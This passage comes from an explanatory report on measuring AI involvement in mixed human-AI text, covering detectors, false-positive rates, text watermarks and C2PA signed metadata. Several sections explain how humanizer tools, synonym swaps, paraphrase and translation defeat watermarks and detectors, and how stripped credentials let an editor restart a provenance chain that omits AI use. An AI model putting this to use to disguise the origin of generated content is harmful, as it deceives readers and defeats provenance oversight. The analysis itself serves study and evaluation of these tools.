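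Alman and Vassilevska Williams avoided this by signing the paper and crediting Claude on the first page, which works because they did enough to be authors in the ordinary sense. The Anthropic researchers who confirmed the invariant subspace proof could answer for its correctness, but on the public record they have a weaker claim to have contributed substantially to the work. A journal that applied ICMJE's test strictly would have to remove Claude from the byline and might struggle to find anyone eligible to replace it.

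A more accurate record would list the source of a result separately from the person or organisation accountable for it. Hexagon nearly does this. Its page for the 3-SAT paper lists Anthropic as the contributor, and the provenance statement describes Claude's part. But the page's citation data, which search engines and reference software read, names Anthropic as the author.

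## Estimating AI involvement from the finished text

When an author discloses nothing, a reader may paste the text into a detector. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an instructor who does this with a student's essay and gets the result "98% AI-generated". That figure might be the probability that a model wrote the essay, the fraction of its sentences that resemble AI writing, or a score scaled to look like a percentage. These can differ widely. For example, there could be a 98% chance that a model contributed to the essay even if it wrote only one paragraph.

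Even with a full history, the figure would depend on what is measured. The 1,000-word article is 60% or 75% AI by its wording, but close to 0% by the source of its argument.

### The person's share of the information

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures information instead of counting words. In information theory, less probable events carry more information. A token that a language model gives a probability of one half carries one bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth carries three. The sum of the bits for all tokens is the information in the whole output, written I(y).

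The calculation is then repeated with the person's input x, such as a prompt, an outline or a draft, in front of the model. If the input foreshadows the output, the words become less surprising and the total falls to I(y | x). The human contribution is the proportion of the original information that the input accounts for:

human contribution = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y)

Suppose the model's first draft of the 1,000-word article had 750 words and contained 3,000 bits, or four bits a word. Given the person's outline and instructions, the same draft contains only 1,200 bits. The input accounts for the other 1,800, so the human contribution is 1,800/3,000, or 0.6. The person worded none of that draft, but by this measure their outline and instructions supplied 60% of its information.

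To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had models produce new versions from the whole text, a summary, the title or, except for poems, the subject alone. The score fell as the input shrank. Human annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of examples, and their judgments of which had more human contribution matched the scores 95.93% of the time. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers chose only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. In real ChatGPT conversations, one request to edit or rewrite a text scored 92.86% and one request for creative writing scored 16.14%.

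The measure requires the person's input and the model's probabilities, but ChatGPT does not release its probabilities, so the researchers used open models as stand-ins. The scores mostly kept the same order, but their exact values depend on which model is used. A publisher that required a score of at least 0.5 would have to specify the model.

When the input is missing, the researchers estimate the least a person must have supplied. They assume that any plausible prompt would have made the output reasonably likely, which puts an upper limit on I(y | x) and therefore a lower limit on the human contribution. Some estimates fall below zero, which means a model could plausibly have produced the text with almost no help. This doesn't show that a model did produce it, because someone who writes predictable prose unaided could get the same score.

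Xie and colleagues also stress that information is different from creative choice. Giving a model fifty invoice numbers to put in a letter supplies many bits and no creativity, while a brilliant premise for a story may take ten words. The formula counts everything in the input as the person's contribution, including a poem copied from somebody else. It leaves out what the person does afterwards, such as choosing between outputs or rearranging them, though the researchers acknowledge that these later choices may matter for copyright.

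### Scoring the text word by word

Most readers don't have the prompts or the probabilities. Detectors can work without them because developers train them on texts whose history is known, and they look for similar patterns in new texts. Many detectors assign one label to the whole text. EditLens, by Katherine Thai and colleagues (2026), instead scores the extent of AI editing in the whole text from 0 to 1. In *MIXDETECT*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) score every word.

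For each word, MixDetect estimates whether AI editing affected it and, if so, how substantial the change was. Averaging these estimates gives the scope, Q, which is the proportion of words affected, and the intensity, M, which is the average size of the change among those words, from 0 to 1. Their product, S = QM, is the overall magnitude of AI editing. If a model changes 800 words of a 1,000-word text with an average intensity of 0.25, S is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. If it instead writes 200 of the 1,000 words from scratch, S is 0.2 × 1, which is also 0.2, so a single score would not distinguish light polishing throughout from a new paragraph.

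MixDetect is trained on human texts paired with AI-edited versions. A program first matches the words shared by both versions, then pairs the remaining words by their meaning in context, keeping them in order. Words kept from the original are labeled as unedited. A replacement word gets a higher intensity the further its meaning is from the original word's, and an inserted word gets the maximum of 1. Deleted words get no label because they don't appear in the edited text, so if a model only cut sentences, none of its edits would be labeled. After training, MixDetect needs only the finished text.

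It is fairly good at finding edits. Given a random edited word and a random unedited word, it ranks the edited one higher 88.5% of the time (an AUROC of 0.885, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Its estimates of scope correlated strongly with the reference values (0.88), and its estimates of intensity less so (0.64). For individual replaced words, the correlation for intensity was only 0.38. The reference values come from the automatic matching, so these results also depend on how accurate the matching was.

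MixDetect can distinguish AI editing from human revision. In a set of student-style argumentative drafts, S averaged about 0.011 after human revision and 0.594 after AI editing of the same drafts. Bao and colleagues also trained a version on fully AI-generated texts and had it sort texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated. It scored 0.916 on a measure that averages performance over the three classes, against 0.881 for EditLens. On emails, which its training data did not include, it scored 0.865 against 0.674.

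For the 1,000-word article, this version would ideally give the model's 600 untouched words an intensity of 1 and mark none of the person's 250. It is unclear what intensity the 150 reworded words should get, because the training pairs include human writing that AI edited but no AI writing that a person edited.

| Treatment of the 150 reworded words | Scope (Q) | Intensity (M) | Overall (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
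| The person's | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| AI-affected, with an intensity of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| Entirely the model's | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

These are the values a perfect detector would give under each rule. The closest test of MixDetect's actual performance used AI-generated texts edited by professional writers. Human editing lowered S in 96.8% of the texts for the version of MixDetect trained only on edits, and in 78.0% for the version also trained on fully AI-generated text. But scores fell both in passages the writers had changed and in those they had left alone. The size of the drop distinguished the two kinds of passage with an AUROC of only 0.769, even with the unedited text available for comparison. Picking out the 150 reworded words from the finished article alone would probably be harder. Bao and colleagues warn against using MixDetect as the sole basis for decisions about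 authorship or misconduct.

### AI writers and AI editors

Mixed texts are difficult partly because the traces of AI editing are not a fainter version of the traces of AI writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 45,000 human-written and AI-generated texts with 273,420 AI-edited ones on 14 features of style, such as sentence length and punctuation. The texts included encyclopedia articles, instructions, scientific abstracts, answers to questions and stories.

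The two most consistent differences were that AI-generated text contained a wider range of words than human writing and had a more even distribution of them, as measured by entropy. A simple classifier using all 14 features separated human from AI-generated texts with 91.7% accuracy. Accuracy was above 92% for seven of the eight models that generated the texts, but 79.5% for the eighth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

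AI editing slightly widened the range of words and made their use a little less even. The study also reports that editing sharply reduced the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs. This is hard to reconcile with its breakdowns by type of edit and by subject, which mostly show increases. The classification results are more reliable. The table gives the accuracy for each pair of classes, where guessing would score 50%.

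| Texts to separate | Style features | EditLens, smaller version | EditLens, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-generated | 93.4% | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| AI-edited and AI-generated | 93.2% | 65.8% | 77.6% |
| Human and AI-edited | 69.8% | 87.8% | 93.1% |

The style features are good at separating editing from generation but often misclassify edited text as human writing. EditLens is better at detecting editing. Its figures somewhat overstate its performance, because Shan and colleagues chose its cut-off scores on the same texts they used to test it.

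Detection also depends on how much the model changed. The larger version of EditLens recognised only 46.8% of edited texts when the model had altered up to a fifth of the words, but 98.9% when it had altered between 60% and 80%. When the researchers used its scores to sort texts into three classes, they classified 38.6% of those heavily edited texts as AI-generated. EditLens classified 40.4% of the texts edited by one of Meta's Llama models as AI-generated, against 11.5% of those edited by GPT-OSS. Two students who followed the same rule could therefore get different results because they used different chatbots.

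The 93.2% for style features is encouraging for a teacher who allows AI polishing but forbids AI drafting. However, the study's AI-generated texts were all unedited, and students will often change a model's draft before submitting it, as the person did with the 1,000-word article.

### The limit set by overlap

Better software can reduce these errors, but only up to a point. Schnell explains the limit by imagining that somebody knows the exact probability of every possible essay under two sources, a human writer and an AI. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

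TV = ½ × the sum, over all possible essays, of |P(human) − P(AI)|

The total variation distance (TV) between two sources of essays is 0 if they are equally likely to produce any given essay, and 1 if no essay could come from both. When the two sources are equally common, the lowest error rate any detector can achieve is ½ × (1 − TV).

Suppose only three essays were possible. A human writes them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an AI with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and TV is half their sum, or 0.3. The best strategy is to answer "human" for the first essay and "AI" for the third, and to toss a coin for the second. It is wrong 35% of the time, which matches the formula. At a TV of 0.9 the lowest possible error is 5%, and at 0.1 it is 45%, close to the 50% error of guessing.

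Nobody knows the total variation distance between human and AI text for real essays, and it has no single value. A schoolchild, a lawyer and a scientist using a second language write differently, and a model's output changes with the prompt. The formula therefore doesn't show that detectors must fail, but it does explain why light editing is so hard to detect. If a model corrects three commas in an essay, the same person could easily have written the resulting text alone.

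Some software is designed to increase the overlap. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini rewrite published abstracts and then ran the results through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" designed to evade detection. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged fewer than 4% of the humanized rewrites. The researchers did not check whether the abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so evading detection may have made the text worse.

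More text can make detection easier. Earlier researchers derived a limit under which a detector's AUROC cannot exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. At a TV of 0.3, the limit is 0.755. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that this is too pessimistic for someone with many samples, such as all the posts from one social media account. If human and AI posts differ even slightly, the TV between collections of them approaches 1 as the collections grow.

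This answer works well for a bot account but less well for a student with one short essay. It also assumes that all the samples come from the same kind of source, which isn't true of a person who lets a model write every third post, or of the 1,000-word article, whose paragraphs come from two sources.

### What a small error rate means for honest writers

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can wrongly flag many people if most of those tested are honest. Suppose 10,000 students each submit an essay, and 1,000 of them had a model write theirs. A detector catches 90% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 900 students who used AI and 90 who did not, so about one flagged student in eleven is innocent. If only 100 students had used AI, the same detector would flag 90 of them and 99 honest students, so more than half of those flagged would be innocent.

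The proportion of AI-written essays, or base rate, is therefore as important as the detector's accuracy. Schnell gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human-written ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct. If 1% are, only 16% of its flags are correct. A teacher rarely knows what the proportion is.

Researchers can measure false positives directly on essays written before ChatGPT. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on applications to an American master's programme in public policy, where each applicant had submitted at least five essays. The table shows the range of false positive rates across the 2020, 2021 and 2022 admissions cycles. ChatGPT was released one day before the 2022 deadline, so hardly anyone could have used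 it.

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The strictest settings produce very few false accusations. The "mixed" label, which a co-produced work should receive, is much less reliable. Pangram's looser setting would have flagged an honest essay from nearly one in eight applicants in 2022.

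The rates per applicant are higher because each extra essay could be wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of essays and its errors were independent, a student who wrote 40 essays without AI during a degree would have about a one-in-three chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, the errors may cluster on certain writers, so fewer students would be flagged but some would be flagged repeatedly.

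Karr and colleagues found no false positives among 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 1%. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of the writers had probably used AI, so these are not error rates. The differences between subjects are large. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of those in theology.

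The same study shows that a flag reveals little about what the model did. The researchers asked Gemini to improve the prose of the human abstracts, and Pangram then flagged 80.1% of the recent ones. It flagged 97.3% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch using the article. If a journal receives equal numbers of edited and from-scratch abstracts, a flagged abstract has only about a 55% chance of being one that Gemini wrote from scratch, compared with 50% before the test.

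Whether the 80.1% are errors depends on the rule being applied. The detector correctly identified wording that a model had changed, and Gemini's instructions allowed more than grammar correction. But those authors had still written their own abstracts. The researchers used a single cut-off score for each detector, so a tool designed to separate editing from generation might do better.

Early detectors were especially unreliable for people writing in a second language. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now contributed to them. Many detectors then treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use familiar phrases.

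Some detectors still wrongly flag much non-native writing as AI-generated. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several on non-native academic writing from 2018 to 2022 and found false positive rates ranging from under 1% to nearly 100%. Those that relied on how predictable each token was did worst. Isley and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that international applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged. A university would need to know how its detector performs on its students' writing.

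Human judgement is not an obvious replacement for automated detectors. When five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each for signs of AI, their ratings had an AUROC of 0.70 against GPTZero's labels. This agreement is better than chance but far too weak to confirm or overturn an accusation of AI use.

Before punishing a student, an instructor has to establish that the essay resembles AI writing, that a model produced some of it, that this student used the model, and that doing so broke the rules. Schnell points out that a detector can offer evidence for the first two at most. The instructor can learn more by asking why the student chose a particular example, or how the argument would apply to a new case, though a nervous student may answer badly even about an essay they wrote alone. A model's developer can also make detection easier by adding a watermark to its output that human writing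 would be very unlikely to contain by chance.

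## Watermarks in text that people and AI wrote together

Checking a text for a watermark requires a secret key. Whoever holds the key knows how often the pattern would occur by chance, so they can calculate a false positive rate instead of estimating it from old essays. They can also test one passage at a time, which might show which parts of a co-produced text the model wrote.

### Marked tokens and the test that counts them

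A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The simplest kind of watermark changes the probabilities slightly. Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts*, describe how it works:

1. At each position, a function combines the secret key with the preceding tokens and splits the vocabulary into a marked part and an unmarked part. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
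2. The model adds a small amount to the raw score of every marked token before it chooses, which makes those tokens more likely.
3. To test a text later, the key holder works out the split at each position again and counts the marked tokens. This requires neither the prompt nor the model.

In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues marked half the vocabulary and added 2 to each marked token's raw score. This multiplies a marked token's odds against an unmarked one by e², or about 7.4. If a marked and an unmarked word were equally likely before, the model now picks the marked one 88% of the time. But if an unmarked word had a 99% probability, the model still picks it at least 93% of the time. So the watermark is weak where only one word fits, as in a sum, a quotation or much computer code.

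Let n be the number of tokens in a text, G the number of marked ones, and γ the marked share of the vocabulary. Text without the watermark should have about γn marked tokens, give or take a standard deviation of √(nγ(1 − γ)). The test statistic is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that expectation:

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Text without the watermark scores above 2.33 about 1% of the time, and above 5 in about one in 3.5 million texts. These odds depend on tokens being independent of one another, so a careful tester counts a repeated phrase only once.

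A person without the key will use marked words at the chance rate, whether their prose is plain or ornate. A student writing in a second language is therefore no more likely than anyone else to get a high score by accident, whereas with the early detectors such students were more likely to.

### SynthID-Text and where watermarks are in use

Favouring marked words can make a model's writing slightly worse. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, avoids this by keeping the model's word probabilities unchanged and replacing the random numbers used to pick each word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi can check afterwards whether the moves match its digits.

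SynthID-Text chooses each token by tournament. The model draws several candidate tokens as usual, and the same token can be drawn more than once. SynthID-Text uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a value. It then compares the candidates in pairs over several rounds, keeping the one with the higher value and breaking ties at random, and adds the final winner to the text. To check for the watermark, a tester recalculates the values of the tokens in the finished text and sees whether they are higher than expected by chance.

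Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the model draws two candidates for one round. If the key gives "overcast" a value of 1 and "grey" a value of 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws were "grey", so it wins three times in four. At another position the key will favour "grey" just as strongly. Across many positions each word still comes up half the time, but someone with the key can see that the chosen words tend to have high values. According to Anthropic, Google tried the watermark on part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant change in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

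Text watermarks spread quickly in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (November 2025) listed one for Google's Gemini and none for OpenAI, and found none for Anthropic. The EU has since required providers to make AI output identifiable by machine. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists more than a dozen Claude models that now use it worldwide. OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on 5 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that textGrain was to reach eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU within weeks, and that business customers anywhere can switch it on for some models.

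OpenAI had a working text watermark in 2024 but didn't release it. According to the Future of Life Institute, one reason was that the watermark might stigmatize people who aren't native English speakers. That concern remains even if false positives are rare, because people who ask a model to improve their English would be correctly flagged for a use that many journals and teachers allow.

Few people can test a text for a watermark. OpenAI's detector is open only to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic's is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that this leaves out most readers. Each company also has its own key, so a university that suspects a student used AI for an essay would need access to several detectors, and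 none would flag text from a model that doesn't add a watermark.

### How human writing dilutes the signal

If the key marks half of ordinary tokens and three quarters of the tokens from a watermarked model, the 600 untouched words in the 1,000-word article contain about 450 marked tokens, and the 400 words that the person wrote or reworded contain about 200. The total is 650. Chance would give 500, with a standard deviation of 15.8, so z is about 9.5. Chance can't credibly explain a score that high, so the tester can conclude that a model with this watermark supplied some of the text.

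A watermark score doesn't reveal how much of a text a model wrote. A model that wrote all 1,000 tokens of a text would produce 650 marked tokens if its watermark marked only 65% of them, as might happen in a technical article, where there are fewer words to choose from. A model that wrote less of the text with a stronger watermark could produce the same number. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, told *China Science Daily* (2026) that the watermark cannot determine the human and AI shares of a text.

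If only 100 of the 1,000 tokens came from the model, those 100 would contain about 75 marked tokens, and the person's 900 would contain about 450. The total of 525 gives a z of only 1.6, which about 6% of ordinary texts would reach. But the model's 100 tokens would give a z of 5.0 if tested alone.

| Text tested | Tokens | From the model | Marked tokens expected by chance | Marked tokens found | z |
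|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The article | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 650 | 9.5 |
| An article with a short AI passage | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 525 | 1.6 |
| That passage alone | 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 5.0 |
| A long report containing that passage | 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,025 | 0.5 |

Under these assumptions, a text of n tokens with m from the model scores m/(2√n). Adding human writing increases n but not m, which lowers the score, so even a strong watermark becomes undetectable in a long enough document.

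### Why a search needs a stricter threshold

The tester doesn't know where the 100 tokens are and has to try many passages. Each attempt gives ordinary text another chance to score high by luck. A human-written text of 1,000 tokens contains 901 passages of 100 tokens. With a threshold of 2.33, which ordinary text passes 1% of the time, about nine would pass on average. Overlapping passages tend to pass together, but the chance of at least one false alarm is still far above 1%.

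A simple correction, known as the union bound, divides the acceptable error by the number of tests. To keep the risk for the whole text at 1%, each of the 901 tests may be wrong only about once in 90,000, which raises the threshold to about 4.2. The real passage, at 5.0, still passes. But if the tester tries every possible start and end point, there are about 500,000 passages to test, the threshold rises to about 5.5, and the real passage fails. The correction is stricter than necessary for passages that overlap, but the example shows how an exhaustive search can miss a passage that a more selective one would find.

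### Finding a continuous passage

Zhao and colleagues' first method, the Geometric Cover Detector, limits the number of tests. It cuts the text into consecutive blocks of 32 tokens, then again into blocks of 64, 128 and so on. A text of 1,000 tokens has only 57 complete blocks, so a threshold of about 3.6 would be enough. But a passage may not line up with the blocks. If a boundary near the middle of the text cut the 100-token passage in half, each half would fall in a separate block of 64 tokens, and each block would score only about 3.1.

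This method shows that a watermark is present and roughly where. A second method, the Adaptive Online Locator, then estimates where watermarked passages begin and end. It averages each token's value with those of its neighbours, using wider windows in the middle of a passage and narrower ones near a change. It then selects the stretches where the average is high. Both methods assume that the tester has the key and that the model's words form continuous passages.

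The researchers compared testing the whole text with testing it in blocks, using texts of 3,000 tokens in which a model had written 300. For news-style text with a marked-token watermark, testing the whole text detected the watermark in 60.2% of documents and testing the blocks detected it in 91.2%, each with false alarms on 3.4% of documents. The nominal false positive rate for each block was one in 100,000. With about 180 blocks per document, false alarms should have affected at most about 0.2% of documents, so the nominal rate was probably too low.

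The score for location was the number of tokens in both the true and the predicted passage, divided by the number in at least one of them. A prediction of the right length that started 50 tokens late on a 300-token passage would score 250/350, or 0.71. The Adaptive Online Locator averaged between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the watermark, the model and the type of text. With three such passages in a text of 6,000 tokens, it averaged 0.80. That is accurate enough to direct a reader to the right paragraphs, but the predicted boundaries are approximate.

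For one watermark, the block test found the 300-token passage just as often when the surrounding text grew from 6,000 to 18,000 tokens. The result is less impressive because the researchers kept the same threshold throughout, and a longer human text offers more opportunities for a false alarm.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a method from Meta, combines a similar search with weighting. It gives more weight to tokens where the model had a real choice of words than to tokens where one word was almost certain. Its test still detected the watermark with confidence when only a tenth of the document was watermarked, while the tests of the whole document failed.

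### When the marks are scattered

People also revise a model's text throughout, which leaves the surviving marks scattered among new words. In *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (August 2026), Blanchet, Cai and colleagues worked out when it is possible to locate these marks. They assume that the tester has the key and that each token either keeps its link to the key or has lost it completely.

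Their theory concerns the Gumbel-max watermark, which, like SynthID-Text, preserves the model's probabilities. At each position the key gives every token in the vocabulary a secret number between 0 and 1, and the model tends to choose tokens with high numbers. A human-written token is equally likely to have any number. If the model chose a token that had probability P, the chance that the token's number is at most r is r^(1/P). The median number is therefore 0.993 for a token with a probability of 1%, and 0.50, the same as for human writing, for a token with a probability of 99%. A single token can be strong evidence that the model wrote it only if the model was unlikely to choose it.

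Blanchet and colleagues consider three tasks. Detection means showing that a watermark survives somewhere in the text. Discovery means naming at least one surviving token with hardly any false discoveries. Classification means sorting nearly all tokens correctly. They describe a text of n tokens with three exponents:

- p measures how rare the surviving marks are. About n^(1 − p) tokens keep theirs.
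- q measures how predictable the text is. The model gives about n^(−q) of the probability to words other than its favourite.
- α measures how many unusual words the model could have chosen, which is about n^α.

Detection is possible if p + q and 2p + q − α are both below 1. Discovery, which means locating some of the watermarked tokens, is possible if p + q is below 1 and p is below α. In a text of 10,000 tokens, for example, p = 0.5 means that about 100 tokens keep their marks, and q = 0.2 means that the model assigns about 16% of the probability to words other than the most likely one. If α is 0.25, there are only about ten unusual alternatives at each position, and a tester could detect the watermark but not locate any of it. If α is 0.75, there are about 1,000 alternatives, and discovery becomes possible. The conditions strictly apply as texts grow without limit, so they are only a rough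 guide for real documents.

No combination of exponents makes classification possible. To find all the surviving tokens, a tester would have to include the predictable ones, whose numbers look like those of human words, and would also pick up too many human words.

That result covers only rules that classify each token by its own number. Zhao and colleagues pool neighbouring tokens, so it is still possible to find a paragraph written entirely by AI. The theorem does count against claims that software can label every word of a heavily revised document as human or AI by testing tokens one at a time. In the 1,000-word article, a tester could probably find the 600 untouched words if they stand in long blocks, but could not reliably pick out surviving model words within the 150 that the person reworked.

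Blanchet and colleagues' method, SPOT, looks for tokens with exceptionally high numbers. If 50 tokens in the article have numbers above 0.99, about four should come by chance from the 400 ordinary tokens, so about 8% of the 50 would be false discoveries. SPOT tries a series of thresholds and uses the lowest one that keeps this estimated error within a chosen limit. It must first estimate the fraction of the text that still carries the watermark, here 60%. In simulations with 10,000 tokens, its errors were low mostly where the theory allows discovery. On model-written text with random substitutions, insertions and deletions, it located the surviving tokens more accurately than the Adaptive Online Locator.

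### Detection after editing, paraphrase and translation

OpenAI tested textGrain with a target false positive rate of 1%. It detected about 80% of unedited psychology passages with 200 tokens and 95% of those with 400. Rates were substantially lower in mathematics, where the model has less freedom in choosing words. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December, reports stronger results for Mistral's own watermark. Mistral detected 91–95% of 256-token passages at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and its watermark did better than SynthID-Text and textGrain. OpenAI had found that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, and Meta found its TextSeal better than SynthID-Text. Each developer's comparison favoured its own method, so an independent test would be more informative.

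Light editing reduces these rates quickly. According to *China Science Daily*, textGrain's detection rate for passages of 400 tokens fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. One reason is that each token's mark depends on the tokens before it, so changing a word also disrupts detection for the words that follow. If the mark depended on the four preceding tokens, randomly changing a tenth of the words would leave about 59% of tokens with both themselves and those four unchanged, and changing a quarter would leave about 24%.

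Zhao and colleagues measured how often their block test still found a 300-token passage after changes to it. The table shows the results at their most lenient setting. False positive rates may differ between watermarks, so comparing figures within a column is safer.

| Change to the passage | Marked tokens, new split at each position | Marked tokens, one fixed split | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
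| 20% of words deleted | 82.0% | 96.0% | 85.0% |
| 20% of words swapped | 38.0% | 100.0% | 56.0% |
| Paraphrase by ChatGPT | 16.5% | 51.0% | 13.0% |

The fixed split survives best because a word's mark doesn't depend on its neighbours, though a split that never changes is harder to keep secret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their approach is robust, which is fair for deletions but not for paraphrase, after which the location scores were between 0.03 and 0.22. For the watermark with a new split at each position, testing the whole text did better after paraphrase, at 33.5%.

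A person who translates a watermarked article into another language replaces every token, so the new words should match the key only as often as chance predicts. The expected score is therefore about zero, and the detection rate is close to the false positive rate. Rijo likewise reports that the textGrain signal mostly disappears in translation. But a model that translates a text adds its own watermark. If the researcher with the Portuguese paper had used Claude to translate it, the English version would carry Claude's watermark throughout.

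### Whose idea it was, and whether anyone checked

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could give the releases an AI signature. The warning is correct for translation. For proofreading, Anthropic replies that the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses, and a few corrected commas may be too little to detect. Anthropic also acknowledges that its test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A negative result doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, since the passage may be too short, someone may have revised it, or another company's model may have written it.

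Even a perfect test would examine only the choice of words. The 1,000-word article would score about 9.5 whether the person devised the argument or took it from the model, because the outline affects what the words say but not the key's pattern. The score would also be the same whether the person checked every claim in the 600 untouched words or never read them. Checking affects the score only if it leads to changes, which weaken the watermark. Correcting 60 wrong words among the 600 would lower the score to about 8.5, and so would replacing 60 correct words with wrong ones.

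## Signed metadata and the EU rules on marking AI content

A watermark can show that a model chose some of the words or pixels in a work, but not what happened before or afterwards. Signed metadata can hold that history because it is a written record attached to the file. But anyone can remove the record without changing the work.

The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its records are publicly called Content Credentials. EU law now requires companies to mark what their AI systems produce, and most of the largest AI companies have agreed to use two kinds of mark, one of which is signed metadata.

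### One photograph, three records

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a demonstration outside a town hall. An editor uses an AI tool to remove a police van from it, saves the result, then crops one side by hand and saves it again. The camera and the editing program both support C2PA.

When the photographer takes the picture, the camera writes a manifest, which is C2PA's name for a signed record. The manifest lists statements about the file, such as which camera model captured it and when. It also contains a hash, a short string computed from the image data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. If somebody moved the manifest to another picture, the hash would no longer match.

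The camera then signs the manifest with a private key stored in the camera. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate in the manifest shows whose key it is, in this case the camera maker's. A separate service can add a signed time stamp, which is harder to fake than the time from the camera's own clock.

Removing the van changes the image data, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. The editing program writes a second manifest with a new hash and a standard code indicating that the picture combines captured and AI-generated material. It keeps the camera's manifest in the file, lists the original photograph as an "ingredient" of the new version, and stores a hash of the camera's manifest. The crop adds a third manifest, which links to the second in the same way.

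| Step | What the new manifest lists | Whose key signs it | Earlier manifest it links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Captured by a camera, with model and time | Camera maker | None |
| Van removed | Opened the photograph, edited it with generative AI | Maker of the editing program | The camera's |
| Crop | Opened the edited version, cropped it | Maker of the editing program | The one for the AI edit |

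These links make it hard to rewrite the history. Deleting the AI edit from the second manifest would invalidate that manifest's signature, and the manifest would no longer match the hash stored in the third.

However, the file doesn't contain the earlier pictures. A reader's software can check the cropped picture against the hash in the third manifest. It can also check the camera's signature, but it can't check the camera's hash without the original photograph, so it has to rely on the editing program having done so when it opened the file. Some programs store a small preview of each earlier version, which would let the reader see the van. Without a preview, the reader may learn only that somebody used generative AI, and would need the photographer's original to find out what the AI removed.

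### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the manifest since the key holder signed it, and a matching hash shows that the manifest belongs to the picture it accompanies. The certificate identifies the key holder, if the reader's software trusts the organisation that issued it.

Signing a manifest does not make its statements true. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image and correctly record that a camera captured the photograph. Cameras can also have faults. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a photographer used a camera's multiple-exposure mode to sign a picture the camera had not taken.

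The signature on the record of the crop belongs to the company that made the program. It shows that the program carried out the crop, but not who requested it or whether the request came from an automated script. People can add their own signed identity to a manifest, but C2PA doesn't require it.

Gaps in the history are a bigger problem. If the editor had removed the van in a program that ignores C2PA but leaves the camera's manifest in the file, the hash would no longer match and a checker would warn the reader. But if the program had discarded the manifest, the picture would have no credentials, like most pictures. The editor could then open it in a program that supports C2PA and start a new chain with valid signatures and no mention of AI.

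The chain can still give the person who did the work valuable evidence. A set of manifests could list edits like those in Invoke's video of *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, with signed times, although it would not include the reasons for the edits.

### How files lose their credentials

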